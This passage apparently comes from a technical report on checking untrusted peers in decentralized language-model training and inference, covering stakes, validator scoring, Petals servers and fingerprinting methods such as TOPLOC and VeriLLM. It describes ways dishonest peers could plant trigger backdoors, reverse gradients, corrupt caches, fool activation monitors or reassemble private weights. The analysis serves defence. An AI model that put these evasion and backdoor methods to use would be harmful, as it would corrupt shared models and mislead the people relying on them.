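A large stake also puts honest peers at risk. If they make a profit of m per unit and the network wrongly slashes them at a rate of f per unit, they earn m/f on average before each wrongful slashing. Taking part is worthwhile only if

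S < m/f.

Take c = 1, m = 0.2 and q = 0.05. The stake has to exceed 20. If f is 0.001, honest peers can accept a stake of up to 200. If f is 0.01, their limit is also 20, so no stake both deters cheats and leaves honest peers a profit. (The lower limit is really c/(q − f), because honest peers risk their stakes too. With f at 0.001, this raises it only from 20 to 20.4.)

Checking more of the work lowers the stake that the network needs, but it can't create a workable stake where none exists. Let a be the share of units that the verifier checks, d the chance that a check exposes a false unit, and e the chance that an honest unit fails. Then q = ad and f = ae, and a workable stake exists if

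e/d < m/c.

This condition doesn't depend on the audit rate, a. In the example, honest units have to fail less than a fifth as often as false ones. The replay check that Su and colleagues tested easily meets this condition, since at most 0.43% of honest steps failed even before they added their safety factor. If the check covered 1% of steps and caught every false one among them, any stake between about 100 and 4,650 would work.

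Some honest volunteers may fail checks more often than average, though. A volunteer whose graphics card rounds unusually might fail one check in four, and would lose money at any stake large enough to deter cheats. The operator could protect such volunteers by repeating a failed check on the same model of card before slashing anyone's stake.

Verde removes most of this risk by making honest machines produce identical results. Arun and colleagues suggest that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could act as its referee. With f near zero, honest peers could accept a very large stake, but they would have to do all their work with the slower RepOps software.

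The stake needed to deter cheating can be modest. A peer that replays old numbers from a cheap computer saves nearly all of the $1.21 an hour that a suitable cloud machine costs. If a verifier rechecks 1% of the hours and catches every false one it rechecks, the stake has to exceed $121 per machine.

### Attackers that a stake won't stop

A stake of $121 deters someone who cheats to save on rent. If someone also gains B from damaging the model, the stake has to exceed (c + B)/q. For a saboteur who stands to gain $10,000, a 1% chance of detection requires a stake of over $1 million. A monitor that catches crude sabotage every time would reduce this to about $10,000, but it would catch the saboteur only after some of the damage was done. If no check can reveal a planted behaviour, q is zero and no stake is large enough.

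Any penalty on an identity is weaker if the peer can replace that identity cheaply. Suppose a network takes no deposit, a peer saves 1 on each false unit, and a new identity costs 2. If the network catches each false unit with probability q = 0.05, a peer that always cheats saves about 20 before each ban and pays 2 to return. The network should therefore collect the full stake from every new identity before sending it any work. Even this may fail if one attacker controls most of a stage, because comparing replicas could then lead the network to slash the honest peers.

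A peer's reputation can act as a second stake. If a ban costs the peer V in future profits, it loses S + V when the verifier catches it. At a profit of 0.2 per unit, a peer that expects to process 100 more units has 20 to lose, which is about enough to deter cheating without any deposit, but a peer with ten units left has only 2 to lose. Reputation deters less as a training run nears its end, so the network should hold deposits or part of the pay until the last checks are complete.

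An attacker can also build up a good record and then use it to cheat once. This works best where the verifier checks peers with good records less often. If it rechecks 5% of a newcomer's work but only 1% of a trusted peer's, an attacker can work honestly for weeks and then cheat with a fifth of the risk of being caught. It would be safer to reward long service with higher pay and keep checking at the same rate.

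### IOTA's pay for checked work

IOTA's original rule pays miners only for work that a validator has checked. In the design by Quinque and colleagues, a validator follows a miner for one epoch, the time between two full synchronizations. If the work is correct, the miner receives a score equal to the number of backward passes it processed. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating*, a guide from the June 2025 launch, describes the score as the number of activations processed. The score keeps its full value for a fixed time and then drops to zero. A miner's pay is proportional to the sum of its unexpired scores:

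incentive of miner m = Σ (score from epoch n) × w,

where w is 1 until the score expires and 0 afterwards. A miner with scores of 120 and 80 has a total of 200 until the older one expires, and then 80.

Because a miner earns nothing for an epoch that nobody checked, its pay works like a stake. Suppose an honest miner spends 1 on each epoch and earns 1.2 on average. If validators check one epoch in a hundred, a checked epoch has to pay 120. A miner that fakes one epoch saves 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 120, an average loss of 1.2. Cheating therefore loses money however rarely validators check, provided that they recognise the fakes and the miner doesn't know when a validator is following it.

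The drawback is irregular pay. With an epoch of 20 minutes, scores that last ten hours and one validator for every hundred miners, a miner would have no unexpired score 74% of the time. Quinque and colleagues estimate the number of scores a miner holds by dividing the lifetime of a score by the length of an epoch, which gives 30 with the same settings, but that would require one validator per miner. Longer-lasting scores would make pay steadier, but would also let a bad miner keep getting paid for longer.

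Macrocosmos has since changed the rule. According to its *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, an undated description of the later system, validators score forward-pass activations and ignore backward passes. They check whether a miner's activations agree with those of other miners on the same layer, stay consistent over time, have the expected structure and show no signs of repetition. Scores count for about a day.

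These rules don't cover the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the computation. A miner could send honest activations forward and random activation gradients back without lowering its score. Random activation gradients ruined training in the undefended experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues. Macrocosmos may check the backward pass in some other way, but its published rules for scoring and removal include no such check.

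The later formula also makes miners compete for a fixed pot:

miner's share = (its score / all scores in the run) × (1 − b) × v × a.

Here v is the share of the network's rewards that this training run receives, a is the fraction of the scoring period for which the run was active, and b is the fraction of its rewards that the run withholds from miners. If a run receives half of the network's rewards, was active for the whole period and withholds 10%, a miner with 2% of the run's scores gets 0.9% of the network's rewards.

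Dividing a fixed pot gives miners a reason to harm one another. Fifty miners with equal scores each receive 2% of the run's pay. If one sends activations so bad that ten miners in later stages score zero, its share rises to 2.5%. Paying a fixed price for each unit of checked work would remove this motive.

The operator of each run also chooses whether to remove nobody, the lowest scorers on each layer after every epoch, or everyone who scores at or below a threshold. Removing the lowest scorers expels honest miners even if nobody cheats. If one of ten equally good miners has to leave each epoch, a miner lasts ten epochs on average and has to recover its entry price in that time. Macrocosmos can also ban a miner operator, which removes all of its miners at once. This is harder to evade than a ban on one identity, as long as Macrocosmos knows which identities belong to the same operator.

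### Crediting peers by their routes

IOTA could pay each miner according to how much it improves the final result, instead of scoring its messages. That was the plan for CLASP, which compares the losses of passages that took different random routes. CLASP draws on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the team's result when that member joins, over every order in which the team could form. A pipeline can't run with a stage missing, so the practical comparison is between routes that use a peer and routes that use one of its replicas.

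In this example, the first stage has peers A1 and A2, and the second has B1 and B2. The table gives invented losses for three kinds of cheating. If every peer were honest, the loss would be 4.0 on every route.

| Route | A2 sends noisy activations | B2 hides a trigger | B2 reverses activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| A1 to B2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| A2 to B1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
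| A2 to B2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In the noisy case, the average loss is 4.4 on routes with A2 and 4.0 on routes without it, and this difference of 0.4 is what identifies A2 as the culprit. The difference is zero for both B1 and B2, because each receives half of its passages from A2.

CLASP would miss both of the other cheats. B2's hidden trigger doesn't affect ordinary text, so every route has a normal loss. Even if the trigger appeared in one passage in 10,000 and raised that passage's loss by 1, B2's average would rise by only 0.0001. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 36 million passages for the difference to reach three standard errors. Reversed activation gradients raise the loss by damaging the weights that A1 and A2 share, so all four routes get worse together and B2 looks no worse than B1.

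The first column also shows a problem with using CLASP to set pay. A1 and B1 are both honest, but A1 has a difference of −0.4 and B1 has zero. A1 gets the better result only because its replica is cheating. In the toy simulation by Quinque and colleagues, a single malicious miner among the 25 would have an average loss of about 4.95. The honest miners in its layer would average 4.50, and those in the other layers 4.59. The researchers welcome this contrast because it makes cheats easier to spot. But if pay depended on it, someone with two miners in a layer could sacrifice one by having it cheat, so that the other earned more.

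That simulation is still the only published test of CLASP. The fuller demonstration with code that Quinque and colleagues promised does not appear to have been published by December 2026. Macrocosmos wrote at launch that it would integrate CLASP "soon", but the later scoring rules don't mention CLASP.

### Deposits on Bittensor

Bittensor hosts many separate networks, called subnets, including IOTA. Bittensor has a form of deposit for miners called registration collateral. According to Taostats' *Miner registration collateral*, the feature is live but off by default, and each subnet's owner decides whether to use it. Macrocosmos' rules for IOTA mention no deposit.

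Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes a deposit that miners recover as they earn. A miner pays a price T to register. The subnet locks a share p of it as the deposit and burns the rest, which the miner never gets back. For each token the miner then earns, the subnet unlocks k tokens of the deposit. If T is 10 tokens, p is 80% and k is 1, the subnet burns 2 tokens and locks 8, and the miner recovers the 8 by earning 8.

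Validators who suspect a miner of cheating stop scoring it, so it earns nothing and any of its deposit that is still locked stays locked. The blockchain never determines whether the miner cheated, and it never slashes the deposit. If the validators decide they were wrong, they can start scoring the miner again and the deposit resumes unlocking. A wrongful accusation therefore costs an honest miner some earnings but not its deposit, which makes larger deposits tolerable.

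Bittensor illustrates the deterrent with a subnet that pays for trading signals. A miner builds a good record with a strategy that looks excellent for months and then collapses. Registration costs 10 tokens and the miner earns 80 before the collapse, for a profit of 70. The proposed remedy is to burn 1 of the 10 tokens and lock the other 9, unlocking 0.2 for each token earned. A cheat who earns E before the validators notice ends up with E + 0.2E − 10, and so has to earn about 8.3 to break even.

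But this formula applies only while part of the deposit is still locked. The miner in the example recovers the full 9 after earning 45. Once it has earned 80, it has lost only the burned 1, so its profit is 79, compared with 70 if the whole price were burned. At the same price, collateral never costs a cheat more than burning the whole price. Its advantage is that honest miners lose 1 instead of 10, so a subnet can charge a higher price without driving them away.

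A subnet can require a minimum deposit to keep it from running down. Miners can set a floor below which their own deposits will not unlock, and validators can refuse to score anyone whose deposit is too small. In an example based on Lium, a marketplace for renting graphics cards, validators require 25 tokens per machine and stop scoring a miner that withdraws a machine during a rental. False activations are harder to notice than a missing machine and may go undetected for a long time. A training network would need to set its minimum above c/q, using the detection rate it actually achieves.

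The registration price discourages an attacker from registering many identities at once, but does little against one who registers them slowly. Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments* describes a change in April 2026 that makes the price jump after each registration and then decay, and removes the old limits on how fast newcomers can register. If the price started at 1 and rose by 25% with each registration, eight registrations in quick succession would cost about 20, while an attacker who waited for the price to return to 1 after each one would pay 8.

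Another Macrocosmos subnet, which pays miners to collect social media posts, has a reputation rule. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* documentation, it multiplies a miner's score by its credibility raised to the power of 2.5. Credibility is a moving average of the share of the miner's data that passes validation. A miner that fakes 10% of its data has a credibility of about 0.9 and loses 23% of its score, more than twice the share of work it saved. Validators can check a post by looking it up again, but they can't look up the correct activation, so in training the same rule would only be as reliable as the replay or monitoring used to check activations.

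### Paying the checkers

Stakes deter cheating only if somebody keeps checking the work, but checking becomes unprofitable when deterrence succeeds. Suppose a check costs 1 and a verifier earns a reward R for exposing a cheat. If 1% of the work is false, checking is profitable when R exceeds 100. If deterrence reduces this to 0.01%, R has to exceed 10,000. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) adopted a solution from an earlier blockchain design, in which the network would occasionally force errors and pay a jackpot to anyone who found them, so that verifiers always had something to find. Peers would also put up stakes, and whistleblowers would check the verifiers.

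Forced errors would be awkward in a pipeline because the next stage would train on them. To prevent this, the peer would have to send the correct activation to the next stage and the false one only to the verifier.

IOTA's launch rules also gave validators a way to avoid work. Validators submitted their scores to the orchestrator, which pooled them, and every validator then used the pooled scores to set miners' pay. Unless the orchestrator tracked who had done the checking, a validator that checked no miners could download the pooled scores and agree perfectly with the others. Macrocosmos presents the agreement that pooling produces as a strength.

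Gensyn now marks its 2022 design as out of date, and no slashing rule for training seems to have replaced it. In December 2025, Gensyn announced a token that would "coordinate payments, staking & security" (Gensyn, 2025), and its *Identity and settlement for agents and ML* describes a blockchain that settles stakes and reputation. But Gensyn's documentation index lists no page on staking or slashing and marks RL Swarm, its public training experiment, as paused. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* lists one existing product, a prediction market that opened in April 2026. Pluralis Research's published entry requirements for Pluralis-8B did not include a deposit.

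There appears to be no public record of any network slashing a stage peer. The recorded cases of gaming come from IOTA's predecessor, in which each miner trained a complete model and the miner with the best one took all the rewards. Quinque and colleagues say that this encouraged miners to hoard their models, and Macrocosmos' *Pre-Training* page lists a Halloween post about miners' "trick-or-treat tactics". Paying for each unit of work removed the reason to hoard, but it made faking work profitable for anyone who could get past the checks.

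## Checking servers in Petals-style inference and fine-tuning

Checking a stage peer is easier when the weights never change, as in Petals, a system for running and adapting finished public models on volunteers' machines. Anyone can download the model and rerun a request weeks later. A dishonest peer can damage only the results it sends to the people it serves, not the shared model.

### How Petals divides the work

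*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes two roles, servers and clients. Servers are the stage peers, and each holds several consecutive transformer blocks, the repeated layers that do most of the computation. A client is a model user's machine. It holds the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. For BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, the client holds 3.6 billion of them and needs no graphics card.

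To generate text, the client picks a chain of servers that together hold all the blocks. It sends the prompt's vectors through the chain, chooses the next token from the final activation, sends that token's vector through the chain, and repeats. Each server caches the attention keys and values it computed from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens per second on 14 machines in Europe and North America.

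Fine-tuning uses the same servers, which keep their blocks frozen while the client trains a small set of added parameters. In prompt tuning, for example, the client might put 16 trainable vectors (about 229,000 numbers for BLOOM) in front of every text. It computes the loss locally and sends the activation gradient back through the chain, and the first server returns the gradient for the 16 vectors. The client can also train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

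### What a dishonest server can do

The server with the last blocks has the most direct control over generated text. Because the output layer is public, this server can search for an activation that gives its chosen token the highest score, and so dictate the reply token by token. A server in the middle has less direct control, but it could load altered weights that respond to a trigger word. Ersoy and colleagues name Petals-style fine-tuning as a target for their backdoor attack, but they injected the backdoor into a stage that was itself being trained. They leave attacks on fine-tuning with small additions to the model for future work.

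A server can also corrupt its cache. If it replaces the keys and values for the user's instructions, its blocks will use the false entries for the rest of the session, even if the server does all later computation honestly. Replacing the server may not be enough. Suppose stage 2 sends a false activation at token 50 and the client discovers this at token 200. Stage 3 has cached keys and values computed from the false activation, which has also influenced the client's choice of 150 tokens. The client has to discard everything from token 50 onwards and rebuild the caches of the later stages.

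In fine-tuning, any server can falsify the activation gradient on its way back to the client's trainable vectors. Noise would waste the client's training, and a carefully chosen gradient might train the vectors toward behavior the client doesn't want. The Petals papers don't measure either effect. The undefended training experiments described earlier updated every weight in the model, so they are a poor guide to how large these effects would be.

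Servers can read the data that passes through them. The server with the first blocks receives embedding vectors and can recover the text by looking them up in the public embedding table. The client also sends every generated token through this server, so the server can read the replies as well as the prompts.

A dishonest server can attract clients by exaggerating its speed. Servers measure and announce their own throughput, and clients use these figures and the network delays they measure themselves to pick the fastest chain. Honest servers choose the blocks with the lowest total throughput, so an inflated figure also steers them away from the attacker's blocks.

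### How far the harm reaches

In joint training, one peer's false numbers end up in weights that everyone shares, whereas a Petals server's false numbers reach only the clients whose requests pass through it. The harm stops when those clients switch to another server. Other clients can fine-tune on the same blocks at the same time without being affected.

Recovery also requires little storage. The 16 trained vectors take up less than a megabyte at four bytes per number, so a client could save a copy after every step and restore any of them. By comparison, a full checkpoint of Pluralis-8B took about 103 gigabytes.

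The harm can still spread if the client shares the results. Petals lets users publish their trained additions on the Hugging Face Hub, a public library of models. If a dishonest server has planted a behaviour in one of these additions, everyone who downloads it gets that behaviour, including people who have never used Petals.

### What Petals built and what it only proposed

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes the later design and tests how well it copes with crashes. The client logs the inputs it sends to each stage, so a replacement server can rebuild a lost cache. In a test with a smaller BLOOM model, 1,024 tokens and a 1% chance of failure per message, this method generated 2.17 tokens per second. When the client instead restarted from scratch after each failure, generation didn't finish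 within an hour.

None of this detects a server that answers promptly with false numbers. The papers mostly propose remedies for that problem without building them.

| Measure | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each stage's inputs | rebuild a lost cache | built, for crashes |
| Ban and reroute after a failed request | keep the session going | built, for crashes |
| Private swarm | use only known people's servers | available |
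| List of blocked servers | avoid servers the client distrusts | added in a later release |
| Checksums of activations | show that the client and the next server received the same numbers | described as an option |
| Pledges and bounty hunters | make cheating expensive | proposed in 2022 |
| Validators that send test requests | find and ban dishonest servers | proposed in 2023 |
| Separate chains for one request | compare the results | proposed in 2023 |

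The checksums matter because servers send each activation directly to the next server, with a copy to the client. If the checksums match, the client's log matches what the next server received, but the activation may still be wrong.

Under the 2022 proposal, a server would deposit points as a pledge and publish a hash of its inputs and outputs for each request. Anyone who found a wrong output could claim the pledge once a trusted third party confirmed the error. But rounding differences would expose honest servers to false claims unless the network used a system like Verde.

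Both papers advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up their own swarm. An older version of the Petals project page also asks users not to process sensitive data on the public swarm, and warns that servers could maliciously change inputs and outputs.

### Checks that a client can run

The simplest check is to send a request through another chain with no servers in common. Clients need this check more often when chains are longer. If 5% of servers are dishonest, a chain of three has a 14% chance of containing at least one. BLOOM needs 22 servers if each has an 8-gigabyte card, which raises the chance to 68%.

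The client should send the finished text through the other chain and compare the activations, allowing for small differences. It shouldn't compare two separately generated replies, because honest replies can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software and produced 80 different texts, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and therefore all the text after it.

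Replaying the text is also faster than generating it again, because the tokens are already known and the servers can process them all in one pass. When Borzunov and colleagues ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on three 16-gigabyte T4 cards, it generated 2.29 tokens per second but processed known text at 45.4 tokens per second. Generating 128 tokens took 56 seconds, and replaying them would take less than three.

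The saving is smaller on busy servers, which generate many replies at once and so use their cards more efficiently. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual advantage of replaying at three to five times. If a check takes a fraction r of the time of the original request, and the client checks one request in every k, the extra cost is

r/k.

The table uses this formula for three kinds of check. The last column assumes that the client chooses requests at random, the server tampers with every reply, and every check detects the tampering.

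| Requests checked | Generate again | Replay, 4 times as fast | Replay, 20 times as fast | False replies accepted before the first catch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 99 |

When a swarm is idle, checking every reply adds so little burden that there is hardly any reason to check only a sample. On busy servers, checking one reply in ten is a reasonable compromise for casual use, but not if a single false reply could do serious harm.

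If the two chains disagree, the client still has to find the server at fault. It can send the inputs it logged for each stage to another server with the same blocks and see which stage's output doesn't match. The other server might be the dishonest one, so a third server or a trusted machine has to determine which output is correct.

That trusted machine could be the client's own. A single T4 can run Llama 2 by loading the blocks from main memory a few at a time, which takes about 35 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight. Generating 128 tokens would take about 15 minutes, which is why people use Petals. But Borzunov and colleagues measured 18 tokens per second for known text, so the same machine could check a 128-token reply in about seven seconds. With 64 such replies in a batch, it reached 140 tokens per second, enough to check them all in about a minute.

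Checking fine-tuning adds proportionally more time than checking inference, because training already processes known text in one pass, so a replay is no faster than the original. In one BLOOM test, the forward pass ran at 196 tokens per second and the backward pass at 57, so the forward pass took about 23% of the time. Repeating every tenth step in full would add 10% to the training time. Repeating only the forward pass of those steps would add 2.3% but would miss false activation gradients.

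A client could also test a gradient without repeating the backward pass. It can use the gradient to predict how much a small change to its trainable vectors will change the loss, then make that change and measure the loss with another forward pass through a different chain. If the loss rises by 0.02 when the client predicted a fall of 0.02, a server has probably reversed the gradient's signs, which is the tampering that Sentinel failed to detect. Rounding could hide small errors, and some errors might not affect the prediction for the direction the client tests, so the client should try random directions too. Nobody appears to have tried this in Petals.

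Testing servers with inputs whose correct outputs are known takes even less computation. The client runs a stage once on a trusted machine, saves the input and output, and later sends that input to any server with the same blocks. Because the weights are frozen, the saved output stays correct. A server could store the correct answer to a test and return it when the test is repeated, so the client needs a steady supply of new tests. Borzunov and colleagues add that tests should look like ordinary requests, or servers could be honest only with the validators. Even then, passing a test shows only that the server was honest on that input, so a server that targets one client can pass every test that others send.

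None of these checks protects privacy, and sending a request through a second chain exposes it to twice as many servers. A private swarm is better for confidential text, and it can be small, since three T4 cards were enough for Llama 2.

### Fingerprints of the whole model

Since 2025, researchers have developed more compact checks on companies that run models for customers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest numbers in the model's final activation once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones, so honest machines tend to agree on them. The provider stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for the numbers and their positions. A verifier then runs the finished text through the whole model and compares its activations with the record.

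The comparison mainly counts how many of the 128 numbers have a different exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. At most 28 differed between honest machines, while at least 67 differed when the provider had secretly altered the prompt. The method made no mistakes in the tests with the limit set at 38. The researchers chose their limits after looking at these same measurements, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on new hardware or against new attacks. They also warn that small changes to the weights are much harder to detect. A dishonest server in a pipeline could make such changes.

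Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activation by multiplying it by a random matrix, which produces a short list of numbers. The verifier then measures how far this list is from the one it computes itself. From two tokens, the method detected when a provider had reduced the weights to four bits to save money, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). It also needed 25–75% less traffic than earlier fingerprints.

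In a pipeline, this method would also need the verifier to choose the matrix after the server has sent its activation. If the matrix reduces 4,096 numbers to 8, a server that already knows it can change the activation in 4,088 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint. A Petals client can easily choose the matrix afterward, because it already has the full activation.

Petals also avoids a weakness that both kinds of fingerprint share. A provider can write the reply with a small model, then run the large model once over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. Petals servers can't wait for the finished text because the client chooses each token itself, and only after it has received the activation. For providers that choose the tokens themselves, Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness with Token-DiFR, which fixes the random choices in advance and checks whether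 the provider chose the right tokens. It detected four-bit weights within 300 tokens and adds no work for the provider.

### Checking one stage at a time

The fingerprints can show that something in the chain is wrong, but not which server is responsible. *VeriLLM* checks each stage separately. A central scheduler logs the activations at every stage boundary, much as a Petals client does. After the reply is finished, the scheduler gives each verifier the logged inputs for one stage. The verifier needs only that stage's weights, and verifiers can check all the stages at the same time. Verification requests use the same format as ordinary ones, so a server can't easily tell when it is verifying.

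| Method | What the verifier reruns | Identifies the stage | Result in tests | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | the whole model | no | no errors | 0.26 ms per token for the provider; 81 ms to validate |
| Activation-DiFR | the whole model | no | AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens | 25–75% less traffic than earlier fingerprints |
| Token-DiFR | the whole model | no | AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens | none for the provider |
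| *VeriLLM* | one stage | yes | over 99.8% of attacks detected | 3.5% of the time per request |

*VeriLLM* tested its system on ten machines with a model of 7 billion weights. Most of the attacks saved work, such as by using less precise weights or stopping early. The system caught the attacks within three seconds on average, but none was tailored to the verifier's tolerance.

The paper's figure of about 1% for verification overhead is hard to accept. The paper calculates it by dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, but that formula gives 80% for its own speed test, which uses a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. In the measured breakdown, verification takes 48 of 1,372 milliseconds, or 3.5%, but this counts only the added waiting time. If three verifiers replay each stage, and replaying is three to five times as fast as generating, they use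 60–100% as much GPU time as the original request. An operator who wanted to check every reply would have to provide that extra GPU time, or use one verifier and accept the risk that it is dishonest.

None of the four methods covers activation gradients, so they can't fully protect fine-tuning. Per-stage replay could be extended to the backward pass if the client also logged the gradients it sent and received.

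Cryptographic proofs are too slow for both training and text generation. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims for a lighter method that would let a client check a reply without rerunning the model, and lists inference chained across several parties as a possible use.

### Use in 2026

It is unclear whether the public Petals swarm is still active. Safety CLI, which tracks software packages, lists version 2.2.0.post1 as the latest release. The changelog includes an option to block servers, but the client has to find out by other means which servers to block.

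At least one real network of untrusted machines has used output checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run in which outside machines generated text for reinforcement learning, and validators used TOPLOC to audit it up to 100 times as fast as the machines produced it. The validators could check a random sample, paying for valid batches and penalising invalid ones. *VeriLLM* is the closest equivalent for models split into stages, but its published results come from a prototype, not a public network.

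## Checking stages while keeping the weights private

Petals clients can recheck any server's work because the weights are public. Pluralis Research wants its models to be non-extractable, so that nobody can run them outside the network. This makes checking harder, because anyone who can rerun every stage has the whole model.

### Why a network would hide its own model

A model's earnings can pay its contributors only if customers have no cheaper way to use it. Long (2025) argues in *A Third Path* that anyone with a full copy of the model could compress it, run it in a data centre and undercut the network.

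Long and colleagues measure how well a network prevents this with the excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = (compute needed to obtain an equivalent model by attack) / (compute needed to train it from scratch).

A ratio of 0 means that copying takes practically no effort, and a ratio of 1 means that an attacker saves nothing by copying. Long's original definition of non-extractability requires a ratio of at least 1. The later paper suggests that a ratio above 0.1 is probably enough to put copying beyond an attacker's means, because a tenth of a very large training run is still enormous.

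Splitting the model into stages doesn't keep the weights private by itself. An attacker with one machine can copy a stage's weights, leave, rejoin under a new name and copy another. If the network has 16 stages and assigns newcomers at random, the attacker needs 54 visits on average to collect them all, or a little over two days at one visit an hour.

### Making old pieces stop fitting

The design for Unextractable Protocol Models, which Long and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, keeps changing the weights so that pieces from different times don't work together. At regular intervals, each pair of neighbouring stages does the following:

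1. The earlier stage draws a random invertible matrix, T, and sends it to the later stage.
2. The earlier stage multiplies its last weight matrix, V, by T.
3. The later stage multiplies its first weight matrix, U, by the inverse, T⁻¹.
4. Both stages delete T.

The model's output stays the same because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU, but the activation between the two stages changes because it is now written in a different basis.

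In this example, each activation has two numbers and the input is (1, 1). Semicolons separate matrix rows. The first transform is [0 1; −1 0], a quarter turn, and the second is [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the two numbers.

| Weights | V in stage 1 | U in stage 2 | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1 0; 2 1] | [2 0; 1 1] | (3, 1) | (7, 1) |
| After the first transform | [0 1; −1 2] | [−1 −1; 2 0] | (−1, 3) | (7, 1) |
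| After the second transform | [1 0; 2 −1] | [2 0; −1 −1] | (3, −1) | (7, 1) |
| V from after the first, U from after the second | [0 1; −1 2] | [2 0; −1 −1] | (−1, 3) | (−5, −3) |

The last row shows the result for an attacker who copied the two stages at different times. To make the copies fit together, the attacker needs the bridge matrix, the product of all the transforms applied between the two copies. A newcomer sees the most recent transform, so the network makes newcomers wait for two transforms before joining. In a transformer model, each layer also adds its input to its output. This ties some of the weights to the transforms on both sides of the stage, so a stolen stage has to match both neighbours.

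Long and colleagues tested whether rounding errors build up by applying 10,000 transforms to two small public models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. In 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. In 16-bit formats, the errors eventually made the models unusable unless each machine kept a high-precision copy on disk and applied the transforms to that. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover three and a half days of service.

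At that rate, transforms add about 3% to inference time, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to GPU memory. During training, a transform every 100 steps adds 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory. Three GPT-2 models trained this way had final losses within 0.01 of those from ordinary runs. All these tests ran on single machines, so they don't include the delays of a real network.

The design also restricts the choice of optimizer. AdamW stores an average of squared gradients, and squaring discards the signs needed to carry that average into the new coordinates. Long and colleagues therefore trained with Muon, which stores no squared gradients.

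### What a mismatched set of pieces is worth

An attacker can try to repair mismatched stages by training them further. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2-1B, treating each layer as a stage and mismatching every boundary. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Lowering the perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80% when the transforms were pure rotations.

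These results are well above the 0.1 threshold, but they do not meet Long's original definition. They may also overstate the protection in a pipeline with fewer, larger stages. A model in seven stages has only six boundaries to repair, and everything inside each stage still fits together. The researchers report that models with few mismatched boundaries learned best at a learning rate closer to that of fine-tuning, which suggests that more of the original model was usable. They do not report how much training those models needed.

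A patient attacker could avoid the repair. A dishonest peer can keep T instead of deleting it, so if it stays in one stage it can record every transform at both of that stage's boundaries. In a seven-stage model, machines that stay in stages 2, 4 and 6 would learn the transforms at all six boundaries. A fourth machine could then visit stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 one after another, and the attacker could use the recorded transforms to make the weights from all seven stages fit together.

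Leaving for a while doesn't prevent this either. In the example above, someone with both later copies of V can recover the second transform by multiplying the inverse of the older copy by the newer one. The result is exact for a finished model and approximate during training, because training also changes the weights. Long and colleagues assume that participants know only the transforms between consecutive periods, so their risk estimate omits these attacks. Their advice to keep each machine in the stage it was first assigned would make the recording easier.

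### Rechecking can give the model away

Long and colleagues assume that some form of verification already ensures valid activations. But if that verification means rerunning stages, an auditor who rotates through them collects the weights of each one.

The snapshots that peers save for spot checks make this worse, because snapshots from the same training step fit together. An auditor could ask stage 1 for its snapshot from step 5,000 on Monday and ask stage 2 for the matching one on Tuesday. After visiting every stage, the auditor would have a working model without any bridge matrices. The transforms protect the model only if peers delete their old weights, but replay requires peers to keep them.

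Never letting one auditor see more than one stage would be safer than auditing stages on different dates, because an auditor who replays work from both sides of a transform can compute it.

### Monitoring activations when the coordinates change

Sentinel doesn't need the weights, so it seems better suited to a private model, but every honest peer would look suspicious right after a transform. This is because Sentinel compares each activation with a moving average of earlier ones, and a transform changes the coordinates of the new activations but not of the stored average.

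The average is easy to convert. If every activation h becomes hT, the average m becomes mT, because averaging and multiplying by a matrix can be done in either order. In the example, an average of (3, 1) would become (−1, 3) after the first transform. But the verifier has to know T to do this conversion.

Peers could instead convert the average and return it, with the verifier accepting the version most replicas agree on. But this could also reveal T. If the average has a separate row for each token position, the verifier has the same table in both coordinate systems and may be able to solve for the matrix that connects them. In most of the tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, the model had 1,024 positions and activations 1,024 numbers wide, so the table had just enough rows for a unique solution. Similar rows would make the solution less reliable.

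Converting the average isn't enough for some of Sentinel's distance measures, even if T is a pure rotation. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), the average is (1, 2), and T rotates both by 45 degrees.

| Distance measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length of the difference | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Length after normalising each list | 2.83 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| Share of signs that differ | 0% | 50% |

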